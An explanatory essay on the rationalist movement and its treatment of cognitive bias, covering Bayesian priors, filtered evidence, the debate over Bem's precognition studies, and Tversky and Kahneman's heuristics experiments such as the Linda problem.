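# Rationalism as the Correction of Cognitive Bias, and How It Is Misread

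## What the rationalist movement set out to do

The rationalist movement is a loose community of writers and readers that formed in the late 2000s around two blogs, Overcoming Bias and LessWrong. Its members study how people form beliefs and make decisions, drawing mainly on probability theory and experimental psychology, and try to get somewhat better at both themselves. The movement has little to do with the older philosophical rationalism of thinkers such as Descartes, who held that reason can supply knowledge without the senses.

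The founders of the rationalist movement distrusted their own reasoning, and they said so in the first paragraph of their founding statement. They believed that human beings, themselves included, reason badly in predictable ways and need to correct for it. Other people who call themselves rationalists might mean that they start from unfiltered fact, apply logic to it and report the result. People who trust their own reasoning in this way respond to disagreement by collecting more data, while people who distrust it also ask what is wrong with how they are reading the data they have.

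### From a group blog to a book

Overcoming Bias, a blog that was part of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, opened in November 2006. A notice of the launch, *Transhumanist philosophers want to help you overcome your biases* (2006), listed among the blog's authors the economist Robin Hanson, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had founded a small nonprofit to study the theory of smarter-than-human artificial intelligence. (Transhumanists want to use technology to extend human abilities.)

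Hanson opens his founding statement for Overcoming Bias by asking how we can better believe what is true. He grants that it is useful to seek and study relevant information, but says "our minds are full of natural tendencies to bias our beliefs", such as overconfidence and wishful thinking. Worse, in his view, we tend to be convinced that we know about these biases and have adequately corrected for them, "when we have done no such thing".

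That last point is awkward for the founders, though Hanson included himself by writing "we" throughout. If most people feel that they have already dealt with their biases, the feeling is poor evidence that they have, and a blogger who announces that he has overcome bias is showing the symptom Hanson described.

A few dozen people wrote for the blog, but Hanson and Yudkowsky wrote most of the posts, according to Overcoming Bias' *About* page. Early in 2009 Yudkowsky moved to a new sister site, LessWrong, and Overcoming Bias became Hanson's personal blog. According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, Yudkowsky had run a mailing list since about 2001 and grown frustrated with how its members thought. He tried to teach people Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, but failed. He then researched AI safety, made less progress than he wanted, and turned to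 teaching the reasoning skills he thought such research required.

The 2015 ebook *Rationality: From AI to Zombies* collects hundreds of his posts from 2006 to 2009 into twenty-six themed series. Readers already knew the posts as "the Sequences".

### What counts as a bias

In the introduction, *Biases*, Bensinger (2015), the book's editor, explains the term "bias" with an urn of seventy white balls and thirty red ones. Someone draws ten balls and uses them to guess the total number of reds. If the ten include four reds, the guess will be too high. Such errors go in both directions and tend to shrink as the person draws more balls. But if the white balls are heavier and sink to the bottom, every handful from the top will hold too many reds. Statisticians call this a statistical bias, a gap between the average of an estimate and the true value that a larger sample does not remove. In Bensinger's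 last version, the person has learned that red balls can treat a sick brother, hopes for plenty of them, and so overestimates their number even if the sample is good.

A cognitive bias is a systematic error in judgement that comes from how the mind works, rather than from missing information or chance. Many such errors come from heuristics, which are mental shortcuts that quickly give usable answers and are often but not always right. For instance, people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, which works well enough until news coverage makes a rare thing memorable. The bias is the regular error that the shortcut produces, not the shortcut itself. The term also does not imply unfairness, as "bias" does in everyday use. Bensinger treats cognitive biases as part of how humans in general think, not as the product of a bad upbringing or bad character.

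The contributors disagreed about how to define bias even in the first week. LessWrong's *Overcoming Bias*, an index of the early posts, records that on 25 November 2006 Bostrom proposed to call a bias any non-rational factor that systematically pushes beliefs in one direction. A day later Hanson preferred "cheaply avoidable error". The same day, in *… What's a Bias, Again?*, Yudkowsky (2006) started with truth as the goal and asked what gets in its way.

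Sometimes the obstacle to finding the truth is that the relevant facts are unavailable or too hard to get. Sometimes it is limited computing power. A chess player can see every piece and know every rule but still not find the best move, because there are too many continuations to search. And sometimes the obstacle is the way the mind is built. Yudkowsky reserved the word "bias" for errors of this last kind, and he suggested several ways they could have arisen. Evolution may have favoured winning political arguments over being right, or believing what the neighbours believe to get along with them. Or the brain may use a heuristic that is useful but produces regular errors.

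Yudkowsky uses Plato as an example. Plato's ignorance of general relativity was not a bias, because he had no way to gather the information. But suppose Plato believed philosophers would make the best kings because he was a philosopher, and this belief came from an instinct for self-promotion that all humans share. That would be a bias, whether or not anyone had warned him of it. If he believed it because his father had taught him that everyone has a duty to promote their own profession, Yudkowsky would call it a mistake, an error in what a mind contains, which is much easier to correct once noticed. If he believed it because he had sniffed too much glue as a child, the cause would be brain damage.

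The belief about kings is the same in all of these stories. Whether it is a bias depends on how Plato came to hold it, so nobody can diagnose a bias from the conclusion alone, and a biased belief may even be true. Facts also correct ignorance more reliably than they correct bias. A physics textbook would have fixed Plato's ignorance of relativity, but a textbook on government would not reliably have fixed his self-promotion, because he would have read it already wanting philosophers to win.

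The boundaries are less sharp than this suggests. Brains use shortcuts largely because they cannot compute everything, so an error caused by a shortcut is also partly due to limited computing power. Yudkowsky described biases as a cluster of similar obstacles, without insisting on sharp boundaries, and thought that pointing to a few examples might work better than any definition.

Yudkowsky also wrote that biases "may not even be correctable". This is a real difference from Hanson, whose definition of bias excludes errors that nobody can easily avoid. Yudkowsky's usage is safer for anyone who wants to know whether the project works, because it doesn't assume that improvement is possible.

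### Why the mathematics is not enough

A little over two years later, Yudkowsky's *What Do We Mean By "Rationality"?* (2009) set out the two skills that the movement has talked about ever since. Epistemic rationality means systematically making one's beliefs more accurate. Looking around a room and forming a correct belief about where the bookcase stands is a small example. Instrumental rationality means systematically achieving one's goals, whatever they are, and Yudkowsky noted that these include the good of other people if one cares about it. The word "systematically" matters in both definitions because it excludes success by luck, such as winning the lottery.

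To call a judgement wrong, one needs a standard. Psychologists take theirs from probability theory, for beliefs, and from decision theory, for choices. Yudkowsky's illustration concerns a man called Bill. Some people rate it more likely that Bill is an accountant who plays jazz than that Bill plays jazz. Write A for "Bill plays jazz" and B for "Bill is an accountant". The probability that both are true is

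P(A, B) = P(A) × P(B given A),

and since P(B given A) cannot be greater than 1, P(A, B) cannot be greater than P(A). The ranking is wrong whatever Bill is like.

Yudkowsky argued that although these rules are clear, nobody can follow them, because they require too many probabilities. For n yes-or-no questions there are 2ⁿ possible combinations of answers, and a complete set of beliefs gives a probability to each. Ten questions make 1,024 combinations, and thirty make over a billion. Three hundred make more than there are atoms in the observable universe, and most people have opinions on far more than three hundred things. Yudkowsky compared the task to predicting the stock market by calculating the movements of quarks.

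Yudkowsky wrote that this is why Less Wrong is a whole site rather than a single page of axioms. People have to seek the truth with a human mind, which requires its own art: learning one's flaws, overcoming biases, avoiding self-deception, and getting into good enough emotional shape to face what one finds. The mathematics still serves as a standard, and nobody has to compute anything about Bill to see that the ranking breaks a rule. Yudkowsky admitted that even this standard fails in places. Theorists dispute, for example, what decision theory requires when another agent has predicted your choice before you make it. There he fell back on the plain ideas of truth and of getting what one values.

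### Truth as the goal

In his 2006 essay, Yudkowsky denied that removing bias was the point, although the name of the first blog suggests it was. He saw no moral duty to "reduce bias", and he worried that people who pick up such a duty from their friends go through the motions of a technique without knowing what it is for. There are also endlessly many ways to be wrong, so avoiding one of them is not enough to reach the truth.

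In a post of 4 December 2006, summarised in LessWrong's index, Hanson raised the possibility that the biases people can see may cancel out others they cannot, so partial correction might make them less accurate. For example, a builder who overestimates both his own speed and the difficulty of every job may still produce estimates that are about right. If he corrects only his view of his speed, his estimates will get worse. Hanson added that nobody should use this as an excuse.

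The movement still states its goal as becoming less wrong. The site's current greeting, *Welcome to LessWrong!*, quotes a verse in which the Danish poet Piet Hein advises the reader to "err and err and err again but less and less and less". Many members prefer the term "aspiring rationalist", as Ruby and jimrandomh note in LessWrong's reference entry on rationality, because it describes an aim rather than an achievement.

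### Away from lists of biases

The movement emphasized biases most at the start. Yudkowsky (2009) introduced the new site in *About Less Wrong* by crediting the "heuristics and biases program" with exposing dozens of major flaws in human reasoning. In that program, psychologists studied mental shortcuts and the errors they cause. The 2015 book also begins with biases, although Bensinger warned readers that poring over lists of them would not be enough.

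The change came largely from people who tried to teach the subject. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) began in Berkeley in early 2012. Julia Galef, one of its founders, recalls in *About me* that she came to the work wanting "mental technologies" to overcome biases. After a year and a half of testing hundreds of versions of techniques on students, Galef (2013) said first, in *Three ways CFAR has changed my view of rationality*, that the line between epistemic and instrumental rationality had become less useful to her. Advice such as "use Bayes' theorem" is too abstract to practise. Habits that people can practise, such as picturing things in concrete detail or not flinching away from a thought, help with both accurate belief and effective action, much as linear algebra is useful in both physics and engineering.

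Galef had also come to think of the mind as a collection of processes that are often poorly coordinated. Before people can revise what they believe, they may have to notice that they hold two contradictory beliefs. CFAR spent far more time on emotions than LessWrong did. One of its exercises, goal factoring, asks people to list what they get from an activity and look for an easier way to get it. A student of martial arts might decide that jogging and carrying a can of Mace would provide the same exercise and safety in less time. If the thought of quitting still makes the student sad, Galef argued, the sadness is probably a sign of a reason missing from the list.

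Galef called these differences of focus and spoke only for herself. Her account is good evidence of what one experienced teacher came to emphasize, but it cannot show that the students reasoned better afterwards. The *CFAR Handbook*, which dates from 2016, has the same practical emphasis. In it, Sabien reminds readers that "mere knowledge of how to exercise does not confer the benefits of exercise".

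LessWrong's reference entry now calls the old framing too limited. Ruby and jimrandomh give two reasons. The first is the replication crisis, in which psychologists repeated well-known experiments and often failed to get the original results. It discredited some of the site's favourite examples, including priming, the supposed power of slight cues to influence later behaviour. The second, more fundamental reason is that removing biases would not leave perfect reasoning, so people have to build skills they never had, such as changing their minds by the right amount or resolving a disagreement.

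CFAR went quiet after 2020 and resumed its workshops in November 2025. Salamon (2025), in *What's going on at CFAR?*, says that about two thirds of the content is the classic material. Most of the rest aims to keep people from applying the techniques to themselves too mechanically. The organisation now invites visitors from many philosophical schools, and CFAR (2025), in *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops*, explains why it still calls this rationality. Some people find that talk of auras or reincarnation helps them describe a pattern they have noticed, and CFAR does not object. But auras are not physically real, people who think they are will make bad predictions, and CFAR still cares about forming true beliefs.

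## Why data alone cannot settle what to believe

People's beliefs depend on more than the data. People start with some idea of how likely a claim is, the cases they see may not be typical, and if they did not look for themselves, someone else chose what to tell them. Probability theory shows fairly exactly how much each of these factors can matter.

### The starting odds

Bayes' theorem, the rule that Yudkowsky once tried to teach his mailing list, is easiest to use in the form of odds:

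posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The prior is the probability a person gives a claim before seeing a particular piece of evidence, expressed in the formula as odds for the claim against its denial. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The posterior odds are the odds the person should hold after seeing the evidence.

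Suppose a medical test detects every case of an illness but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. A positive result is then 20 times as probable for a sick person as for a healthy one, so the likelihood ratio is 20. If the doctor thought beforehand that the patient was as likely to be sick as not, a positive result raises the odds of illness from 1:1 to 20:1, a probability of about 95%. But if there is only one sick person for every 1,000 healthy ones, the same result raises the odds from 1:1,000 to 20:1,000, a probability of about 2%. Of those 1,001 people, about 51 would test positive, and only one of them would be sick.

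The test result is the same in both cases and is equally strong evidence. People often ignore the prior in such judgements, an error psychologists call base-rate neglect.

The figure of 1 in 1,000 is itself data, since somebody counted the sick, and good priors often come from counting. But applying it to the next patient means assuming that the patient resembles the cases counted. If that assumption rests on earlier observations, relying on those requires a similar assumption, so the reasoning must eventually start from something other than an observation.

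### The assumptions a learner needs

Yudkowsky's *Inductive Bias* (2007) begins with someone who sees a swan for the first time, a white one. It is sensible to guess that the next swan will also be white, but this does not follow logically without a further premise, such as "all swans are the same colour". A learner needs assumptions to draw any conclusion from data, and machine learning researchers call these assumptions its inductive bias. The name is unfortunate, because an inductive bias is not in itself an error. Bensinger calls it "valuable and necessary". The premise about swans helps a learner where it is true, but it would mislead one in a place where swans vary in colour.

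An urn of ten balls, each red or white, shows how much depends on such assumptions. Three people watch the same balls being drawn without replacement, but they hold different beliefs about how the urn was filled. Yudkowsky compares these beliefs in *Inductive Bias* and its sequel, *Priors as Mathematical Objects* (2007). All three people give the first ball a 50% chance of being red. Then three red balls are drawn in a row.

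| Belief about the urn | Chance that the first ball is red | Chance that the fourth ball is red, after three reds |
|---|---|---|
| It holds exactly five red and five white balls | 50% | 29% |
| Someone picked a number between 0 and 1 at random and used it as the chance of red for every ball | 50% | 80% |
| Someone tossed a fair coin to choose the colour of each ball | 50% | 50% |

The first person knows that only two of the seven remaining balls are red. The second takes the three reds as evidence that the chance of red was high. The third learns nothing about the fourth ball, because its colour came from a separate toss. All three have seen the same balls, and none has made an arithmetic mistake.

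Yudkowsky concludes that a prior, in its fuller sense, includes how a person will respond to everything they might see, so the figure of 50% alone is not really the prior. For ten balls, one could write the prior as a table that gives a probability to each of the 1,024 possible sequences of red and white.

The third person's table gives every sequence the same probability, so no run of draws changes the prediction for the next ball. For example, 128 of the sequences begin with three reds, and the fourth ball is red in exactly half of them. Someone who starts from complete evenness will, as Yudkowsky puts it, "never learn anything, ever", even though this can look like the most open-minded position. Learning from data therefore requires some prior belief about how past observations bear on future ones.

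The philosopher David Hume identified the underlying problem in the eighteenth century. Logic does not guarantee that the future will resemble the past, because a world where it stops doing so involves no contradiction. Experience cannot guarantee it either, because "it has always worked before" is a reason only for someone who already accepts the past as a guide. Yudkowsky's essays do not solve this problem, but they describe how learners proceed despite it, by starting from assumptions that may be better or worse.

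Some priors are much worse. In *Truth-conduciveness and rational priors*, the philosopher Schwarz points out that there are priors on which everything you have ever seen strongly indicates that John McCain, not Barack Obama, won the 2008 American presidential election. A person with such priors could apply Bayes' theorem correctly. The theorem keeps beliefs consistent with one another, but consistent beliefs can still be false. Yudkowsky remarks that five maps of a city can agree with each other and still not match the city.

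The usual reply, which is often right, is that priors matter less as evidence accumulates. The patient who began at odds of 1 to 1,000 would reach 8 to 1 in favour of being sick after three positive results, if the tests' errors were independent. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay similarly argued that learning eventually heads towards the right answer, except in some unusual cases. Yudkowsky answered that people must also agree on the likelihoods, meaning how probable each observation would be if the claim were true and if it were false. If they disagree about those as well, more evidence may never lead them to agree on the claim.

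### Ninety experiments on psychic powers

Parapsychology, the study of supposed psychic powers, provides a real case. In 2011 the psychologist Daryl Bem published nine experiments that seemed to show people sensing events before they happened. In one, participants chose between two curtains on a computer screen before the computer randomly picked which curtain hid a picture. When the pictures were erotic, participants chose correctly 53.1% of the time, against the 50% expected by chance.

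*Feeling the future* (Bem, Tressoldi and colleagues, 2016) pooled 90 such experiments from 33 laboratories in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies. The average effect was very small, but the Bayes factor, a kind of likelihood ratio, was about 5 billion in favour of precognition. By the convention they used, any value above 100 is decisive. Without Bem's own experiments, the figure was still 3,853.

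Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, used this kind of result to explain why facts are not enough. In his post *Why I Am Not Rene Descartes*, a reply to a blogger who preferred empiricism to rationalism, he observed that a meta-analysis supports the existence of psychic powers, and that you need critical thinking to decide whether to trust it. He had examined an earlier version of the meta-analysis in detail in an earlier post, *The Control Group Is Out Of Control* (2014).

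The obvious defence is a low prior. Wagenmakers and other critics of Bem set the odds against psychic powers at 10²⁰ to 1. Bem's team replied that a Bayes factor of about 10⁹ should reduce these to 10¹¹ to 1. Alexander thought both sides were wrong. By Bem's reasoning, a second batch of similar studies would reduce the odds to 100 to 1 against, and a third would make psychic powers a ten-million-to-one favourite, yet everyone could already predict that such studies would keep coming out positive. The critics, at 10²⁰ to 1, would have to attribute the results to coincidence even if God certified every study as flawless, and Alexander wrote that nobody is that certain of anything.

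The calculation went wrong because it compared psychic powers only with chance and left out the possibility that a flaw in the experiments produced the positive results. The table below adds that possibility, with invented starting probabilities. Results like Bem's are a billion times as probable under either of the last two hypotheses as under the first.

| Hypothesis | Probability before the results | Probability after |
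|---|---|---|
| No psychic powers, sound experiments | about 90% | about 1 in 100 million |
| No psychic powers, flawed experiments | 10% | over 99.99% |
| Psychic powers | 1 in a million | about 1 in 100,000 |

Belief in psychic powers rises tenfold but remains tiny, while belief that the experiments were flawed rises from 10% to near certainty. A second batch of experiments of the same quality would change these beliefs very little, because it would again support both explanations equally. People who start with different views of how often such experiments go wrong will still disagree widely, however many experiments they read about.

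The physicist E. T. Jaynes had set out the same argument in *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, a section of his textbook *Probability Theory* (2003). Gloria Stewart reportedly guessed 37,100 cards, with a one in five chance of being right each time. She got 9,410 right, where chance predicts 7,420, give or take 77. If chance and telepathy were the only possible explanations, her score would overwhelm any sensible prior, including Jaynes's own of one in ten billion for extrasensory perception. Jaynes still did not believe in her powers, because he thought that careless records, selective reporting, a hidden mirror or plain fraud would explain the score equally well, and that each was more probable to begin with.

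Anyone can use this argument to dismiss an unwelcome result by imagining a hidden flaw, so it needs some independent reason to think that flaws are common. Alexander cited a joint experiment by two researchers, Schlitz, who believed in psychic powers, and Wiseman, who did not. They worked in one laboratory with the same equipment and followed a procedure they had agreed on in detail. Each stared at participants over a video link at random moments to see whether the participants' skin showed signs of anxiety. Schlitz's sessions produced strong evidence of a psychic effect, and Wiseman's produced none.

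Alexander also found seven peer-reviewed exact replications in Bem's list. Three had large positive results, two were close to zero and two were strongly negative. He was wrong to mock Bem's team for listing a 2004 experiment as a replication of work published in 2011, since Bem and colleagues explain that Bem had been giving out his materials since 2000. Alexander also admitted that hardly any study in any field would survive the level of criticism he was directing at Bem.

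### A skewed sample

Most of the safeguards that scientists recommend, such as larger samples, repeated experiments and meta-analyses, deal with noise, the random scatter in results that should agree. They do little about an error that all the results share. Bensinger's urn of seventy white balls and thirty red ones, in which the white balls may sink, makes it possible to put numbers on the difference. Statisticians divide the error of an estimate into two parts:

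mean squared error = bias² + variance.

The error is the gap between an estimate and the truth, and squaring it stops overestimates from cancelling underestimates. Bias here means statistical bias. Variance measures how widely the estimates scatter around their average. It is the only part of the squared error that more data of the same kind will reduce.

The true share of red balls is 0.30. Suppose someone estimates it from ten draws, putting each ball back before drawing the next. If the draws are fair, the estimate has zero bias and a variance of 0.3 × 0.7 / 10, or 0.021. Its typical error is the square root of the variance, about 0.145.

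If the white balls sink, the chance of drawing red rises to 45%. The bias is then 0.15, and its square is 0.0225. After 1,000 draws the variance has fallen to about 0.00025, so the sum is 0.02275 and the typical error is about 0.151. This estimate is slightly worse than the one from ten fair draws, despite using a hundred times as much data. Even a million draws would not do better than the ten fair ones, because the bias stays at 0.15.

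The person with 1,000 draws will also be much more confident. An ordinary 95% margin of error would put the share of red between about 42% and 48%, far from the true share. Bensinger warns that more data can even make a biased prediction steadily worse. Someone who first guessed that a third of the balls were red was off by about three percentage points, and the draws will move that guess towards 45%.

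The list of colours doesn't reveal the problem, because a thousand draws from this urn look just like a thousand fair draws from an urn that really does contain forty-five red balls. To find the fault, someone has to ask how the balls were drawn, and to correct it they must shake the urn or estimate how far the white balls sink. Pooled studies have the same problem. Center for Open Science's *Bem is Back* (2014), a sceptic's review of Bem's meta-analysis, notes that people sometimes liken meta-analysis to a goose that eats garbage and lays golden eggs, but the reviewer expected bad studies to produce a bad result.

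Yudkowsky regards statistical bias, a consistent direction in a person's errors, as always a drawback, even though statisticians sometimes accept a little of it in exchange for a large cut in variance. He regards an inductive bias, a consistent direction in how a person revises beliefs, as an advantage when it happens to be correct.

### What the speaker leaves out

Much of what people know comes from someone who chose what to mention. Suppose a coin is either fair or weighted to land heads 80% of the time, and ten flips give four heads and six tails. An advocate who wants a listener to believe the coin is weighted truthfully reports the four heads and leaves out the six tails.

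Each head is 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6 times as probable with the weighted coin as with the fair one, so four heads taken at face value favour the weighted coin by 1.6⁴, or about 6.6 to 1. But each tail is only 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 times as probable with the weighted coin, and the full record, including the six tails, favours the fair coin by about 37 to 1. By reporting only the heads, the advocate has turned strong evidence for the fair coin into moderate evidence for the weighted one without saying anything false.

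Yudkowsky's *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007) explains that when someone says a flip came up heads, the listener's evidence is that the speaker said so, not the flip itself, and the listener should therefore consider how the speaker chooses what to report. A listener who knows that there were ten flips, and that the advocate mentions every head, can infer that the six unmentioned flips were tails and arrive at 37 to 1 for the fair coin.

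Suppose instead that the advocate names four heads, picked at random, whenever there are at least four. A fair coin produces that many in ten flips about 83% of the time, and the weighted coin almost always does. The same statement now favours the weighted coin by only about 1.2 to 1. In Yudkowsky's example, the listener hears of three heads out of ten, and Yudkowsky answers that the probability of a weighted coin "could be almost anything" until one knows how the speaker selected the flips.

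He finds the same structure in the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle based on a game show. A prize lies behind one of three doors. The contestant picks the first door, and the host opens the second to reveal an empty room. Whether the contestant should switch to the third door depends on the host's rule for opening doors, but the contestant sees the same thing under each rule. If the host always opens an unpicked door with an empty room behind it, switching wins two times in three. If the host always opens the second door, whatever is behind it, the two remaining doors are equally good. If the host opens a door only when the contestant has picked the prize, switching always loses.

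Outside puzzles, listeners seldom know a speaker's rule for choosing what to report, so they have to guess it, and their guesses can be self-serving. Yudkowsky warned against using the idea of filtering to dismiss any argument one dislikes. In his example, a clever salesman has a box that may contain a diamond and points out its blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds. The buyer should wonder what the salesman has left out, but the stamp is still evidence. Yudkowsky also thought that people annoyed by an opposing argument probably know their own side's best arguments already, so they have no reason to expect to find further facts in their favour. This assumption seems generous to people who have only ever listened to their own side.

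When a speaker's motives are clear, hearing a second speaker with the opposite motives can help. Courts rely on this, because the prosecution and the defence together have a reason to bring up every piece of evidence. Yudkowsky judged that this works almost as well as one curious investigator when there are two sides. He expected it to do worse on questions that have many sides, or an answer that neither party has thought of.

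### Why more and better data still matter

Data is still necessary, because even a good prior contains little information about what the world is like. In a comment under *Inductive Bias*, Yudkowsky wrote, "Sense data is light, the prior is a camera." A photograph requires both, but its detail comes from the light.

Alexander likewise compared evidence to money, which is good to have in quantity and also good to spend wisely. He noted that someone who has read five studies on a disputed question does not simply defer to someone who has read ten, but asks how the other person chose them and whether they were any good. He even said he would trust a rational person who knew one study far more than an irrational person who knew fifty, citing the hundreds of papers in homeopathy and creation science journals. Those papers show that a large pile of studies can be worthless, but not that one study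 is usually enough for a good reasoner, whose one study might be wrong.

Better data also helped move the dispute over Bem's experiments forward. In *Raising the value of research studies in psychological science*, Kekecs, Palfi and colleagues (2023) asked 15 researchers who accepted the psychic interpretation and 14 who rejected it to agree on a design before anyone knew the results. They recorded the data publicly as it came in and had outside auditors monitor the work. Participants picked the right curtain 49.89% of the time. Unlike another ninety studies of the old kind, this kind of evidence bears directly on whether the earlier experiments were flawed.

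*Metascientific replication project with the advanced meta-experimental protocol* (Walleczek, von Stillfried and colleagues, 2025) was a still larger test, with 26,483 people in three studies. The first study found no precognition but some sign that people guessed slightly worse than chance. The second, planned in advance to check for that effect, confirmed it, with 49.65% correct over 127,000 trials and a p-value of 0.013 (the probability of a result at least that extreme by chance alone). The effect disappeared in the third study, which had 217,800 trials. The researchers thought a false positive or some other fault of method more plausible than a psychic power, partly because of the data from the third study and partly because of a prior, based on the fact that no accepted theory allows for such a power.

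A low prior can also be mistaken. Jaynes writes that when the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace was young, educated people dismissed reports of stones falling from the sky as ignorant folklore, because the idea seemed absurd to anyone who knew mechanics. After meteorites fell at Laigle, France, in 1803 and scientists studied the fragments, educated people, including Laplace, changed their minds.

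## How mental shortcuts produce predictable errors

In 1967 the psychologists Peterson and Beach reviewed more than 160 experiments on how people make statistical judgments. They described the mind as an intuitive statistician and concluded that probability theory could be the basis for models of human judgment. Lejarraga and Hertwig recount that psychologists changed their view dramatically within seven years.

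Tversky and Kahneman (1974) argued in *Judgment under Uncertainty* that people judging probabilities rely on a few heuristics, which are usually useful but sometimes lead to large errors in a predictable direction. Yudkowsky credited their heuristics and biases program when he introduced LessWrong, and it supplied rationalists with many of their early examples.

### Answering an easier question

Tversky and Kahneman began with the example of judging distance by sight. People judge how far away an object is partly by how sharply they see it, which works because distant things usually look hazier. But in poor visibility people overestimate distances, and on a very clear day they underestimate them. Anyone who knows about this shortcut and knows the weather can predict which way the guesses will be wrong.

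Judgements of probability can go wrong in the same way. It is much easier to judge how closely a stranger resembles a librarian than how likely he is to be one, so people judge the resemblance and report it as a probability. Tversky and Kahneman called this the representativeness heuristic. Resemblance is often a good guide because typical things tend to be common, but it doesn't depend on how many librarians there are. When people ranked a list of occupations for a given man, they produced the same order whether they ranked by probability or by similarity.

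A probability is harder to check than a distance because, as Tversky and Kahneman pointed out in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), people who know different things may reasonably give different probabilities to the same event. But probability theory limits which probabilities a person can consistently give. The probability that the man in the next seat on a plane is unmarried must equal the probability that he is a bachelor plus the probability that he is divorced or widowed. If someone's answers break this rule, an experimenter can identify an error without knowing anything about the man.

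Tversky and Kahneman asked 52 students how many seven-letter words ending in "-ing" they would expect in four pages of a novel, and asked 53 others how many with "n" as the sixth letter. The median estimates were 13.4 and 4.7. But every seven-letter word ending in "-ing" has "n" as its sixth letter, so there must be at least as many words of the second kind. The "-ing" ending brings far more words to mind, and Tversky and Kahneman called judging frequency this way the availability heuristic.

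Tversky and Kahneman stressed that the errors they described did not come from wishful thinking. Nobody has a stake in how many words end in "-ing", for example, and several of the worst errors persisted when the experimenters paid for correct answers. These errors therefore differ from the self-promotion of Yudkowsky's imaginary Plato.

### Ignoring how common things are

In one of the experiments in the 1974 article, participants read short descriptions of people and gave the probability that each was an engineer rather than a lawyer. The experimenters told some participants that the descriptions came from a group of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and told others that the numbers were the other way round. The likelihood ratio of a description is the same in both cases, so only the prior odds differ. The odds of "engineer" should therefore have been higher in the first case by a factor of

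(70/30) ÷ (30/70) ≈ 5.4.

In fact both sets of participants gave essentially the same probabilities.

One description was of Dick, a married man of thirty with no children, who was able, motivated and popular with his colleagues. None of this helps to tell an engineer from a lawyer, so participants should have answered 70% or 30%, depending on the share of engineers they had been told was in the group. They answered 50% in both cases. Without any description, they correctly answered 70% and 30%, so they knew how to use the base rate but ignored it when given a few irrelevant details.

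The best-known example is Steve, a shy and tidy man with a passion for detail. Many people guess that he is a librarian. Bensinger compares librarians with salespeople, who are seventy-five times as common in the United States. Suppose that Steve has one of these two jobs, and that the description is ten times as likely to fit a librarian as a salesperson. Then

prior odds × likelihood ratio = 1/75 × 10 = 10/75,

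so the probability that he is a librarian is 10 in 85, or about 12%.

Counting people gives the same answer. If the description fits half of 100 librarians and one in twenty of 7,500 salespeople, then 50 librarians and 375 salespeople are shy and tidy. The description is real evidence, since it raises the probability that the person is a librarian from about 1% to 12%. But it would have to be more than 75 times as common among librarians as among salespeople before "librarian" became the better guess.

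People who judge probability by resemblance also ignore sample size. Tversky and Kahneman described two hospitals, one with about 45 births a day and the other with about 15, and asked which had more days in a year when over 60% of the babies were boys. Of 95 undergraduates, 21 chose the larger hospital, 21 chose the smaller and 53 said the two were about the same. The smaller hospital should have about 55 such days and the larger about 25, because the proportion of boys varies more in small samples.

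The same habit distorts how people weigh evidence. Suppose an urn holds red and white balls, two-thirds of them one colour, and people must judge from a sample whether red is more common. Each red ball drawn doubles the odds that it is, and each white ball halves them. A sample of four reds and one white therefore gives odds of 2³, or 8 to 1, while twelve reds and eight whites give 2⁴, or 16 to 1. Most people find the smaller sample much more convincing because 80% of its balls are red, compared with 60% in the larger sample.

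In urn problems of this kind, people also give odds that are too cautious overall, which psychologists call conservatism. They underreact to a large, dull sample, even though they overreact to a vivid description.

### Linda and the tennis champion

The 1983 article also describes Linda, who became much more famous than Bill, the accountant who may play jazz. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. The question is whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. As with Bill, the combination cannot be more probable than either of its parts, so choosing it is an error called the conjunction fallacy.

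Tversky and Kahneman expected people to notice this once they saw both statements. When people did not, the researchers tried what they called "increasingly desperate manipulations" to make the rule obvious.

| Task | Participants | Share who committed the fallacy |
|---|---|---|
| Rank eight statements, including both about the bank teller | 32 doctoral students in decision science | 85% |
| Choose the more probable of the two statements | 142 undergraduates | 85% |
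| Rate each statement from 1 to 9 | 119 undergraduates | 82% |
| The same, but with "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | 75 undergraduates | 57% |
| Choose which statement to bet on for a $10 prize | 60 undergraduates | 56% |
| Rate each statement from 1 to 9 | 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses | 36% |

Misunderstanding seems to explain some of the errors. People may hear "Linda is a bank teller" as "Linda is a bank teller and not a feminist", which would make their answers sensible. When the "whether or not" wording ruled out this reading, fewer participants made the mistake, but most still did. In another test, 58 students read an argument for each answer, and 65% preferred the argument that Linda resembles a feminist more than she resembles a bank teller.

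The best evidence that resemblance causes the error is that fewer people make it when the resemblance is removed. When Tversky and Kahneman left out the description and called Linda only "a 31-year-old woman", almost everyone obeyed the rule. A different problem produced a similar result. Of 115 students, 58% thought that a man chosen at random was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than just to have had one. When the question made the man over 55 a second, unrelated man, his age no longer helped to explain the heart attack, and the figure fell to 29%.

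The tennis question tested the fallacy in a forecast. In October 1980, soon after Björn Borg had won Wimbledon for the fifth time, 93 people ranked the likelihood of several outcomes if he reached the 1981 final. 72% ranked losing the first set but winning the match as more likely than losing the first set. A comeback fits the image of a champion better than losing a set does. Borg did reach the final, where he won the first set but lost the match, the outcome participants had ranked last on average.

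Expertise did not prevent this error. Tversky and Kahneman gave 103 hospital doctors problems such as one about a patient with a blood clot in the lung, and asked them to rank possible symptoms by likelihood. Partial paralysis is very unusual in such cases, while shortness of breath is typical. In an average of 91% of direct comparisons, the doctors ranked an unusual symptom combined with a typical one above the unusual symptom alone. The experimenters asked 62 of the doctors whether they had taken a symptom listed alone to be the patient's only symptom, and 60 said they had not. Another group of doctors did not defend their answers when discussing them, and most seemed dismayed.

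Offering money did not remove the error either. In a dice game, 65% of the students who played for a real $25 prize bet on a sequence of six rolls instead of a shorter sequence contained within it. The longer one looked more like what the die should produce. But when students read the arguments for each choice, 76% recognised the correct one.

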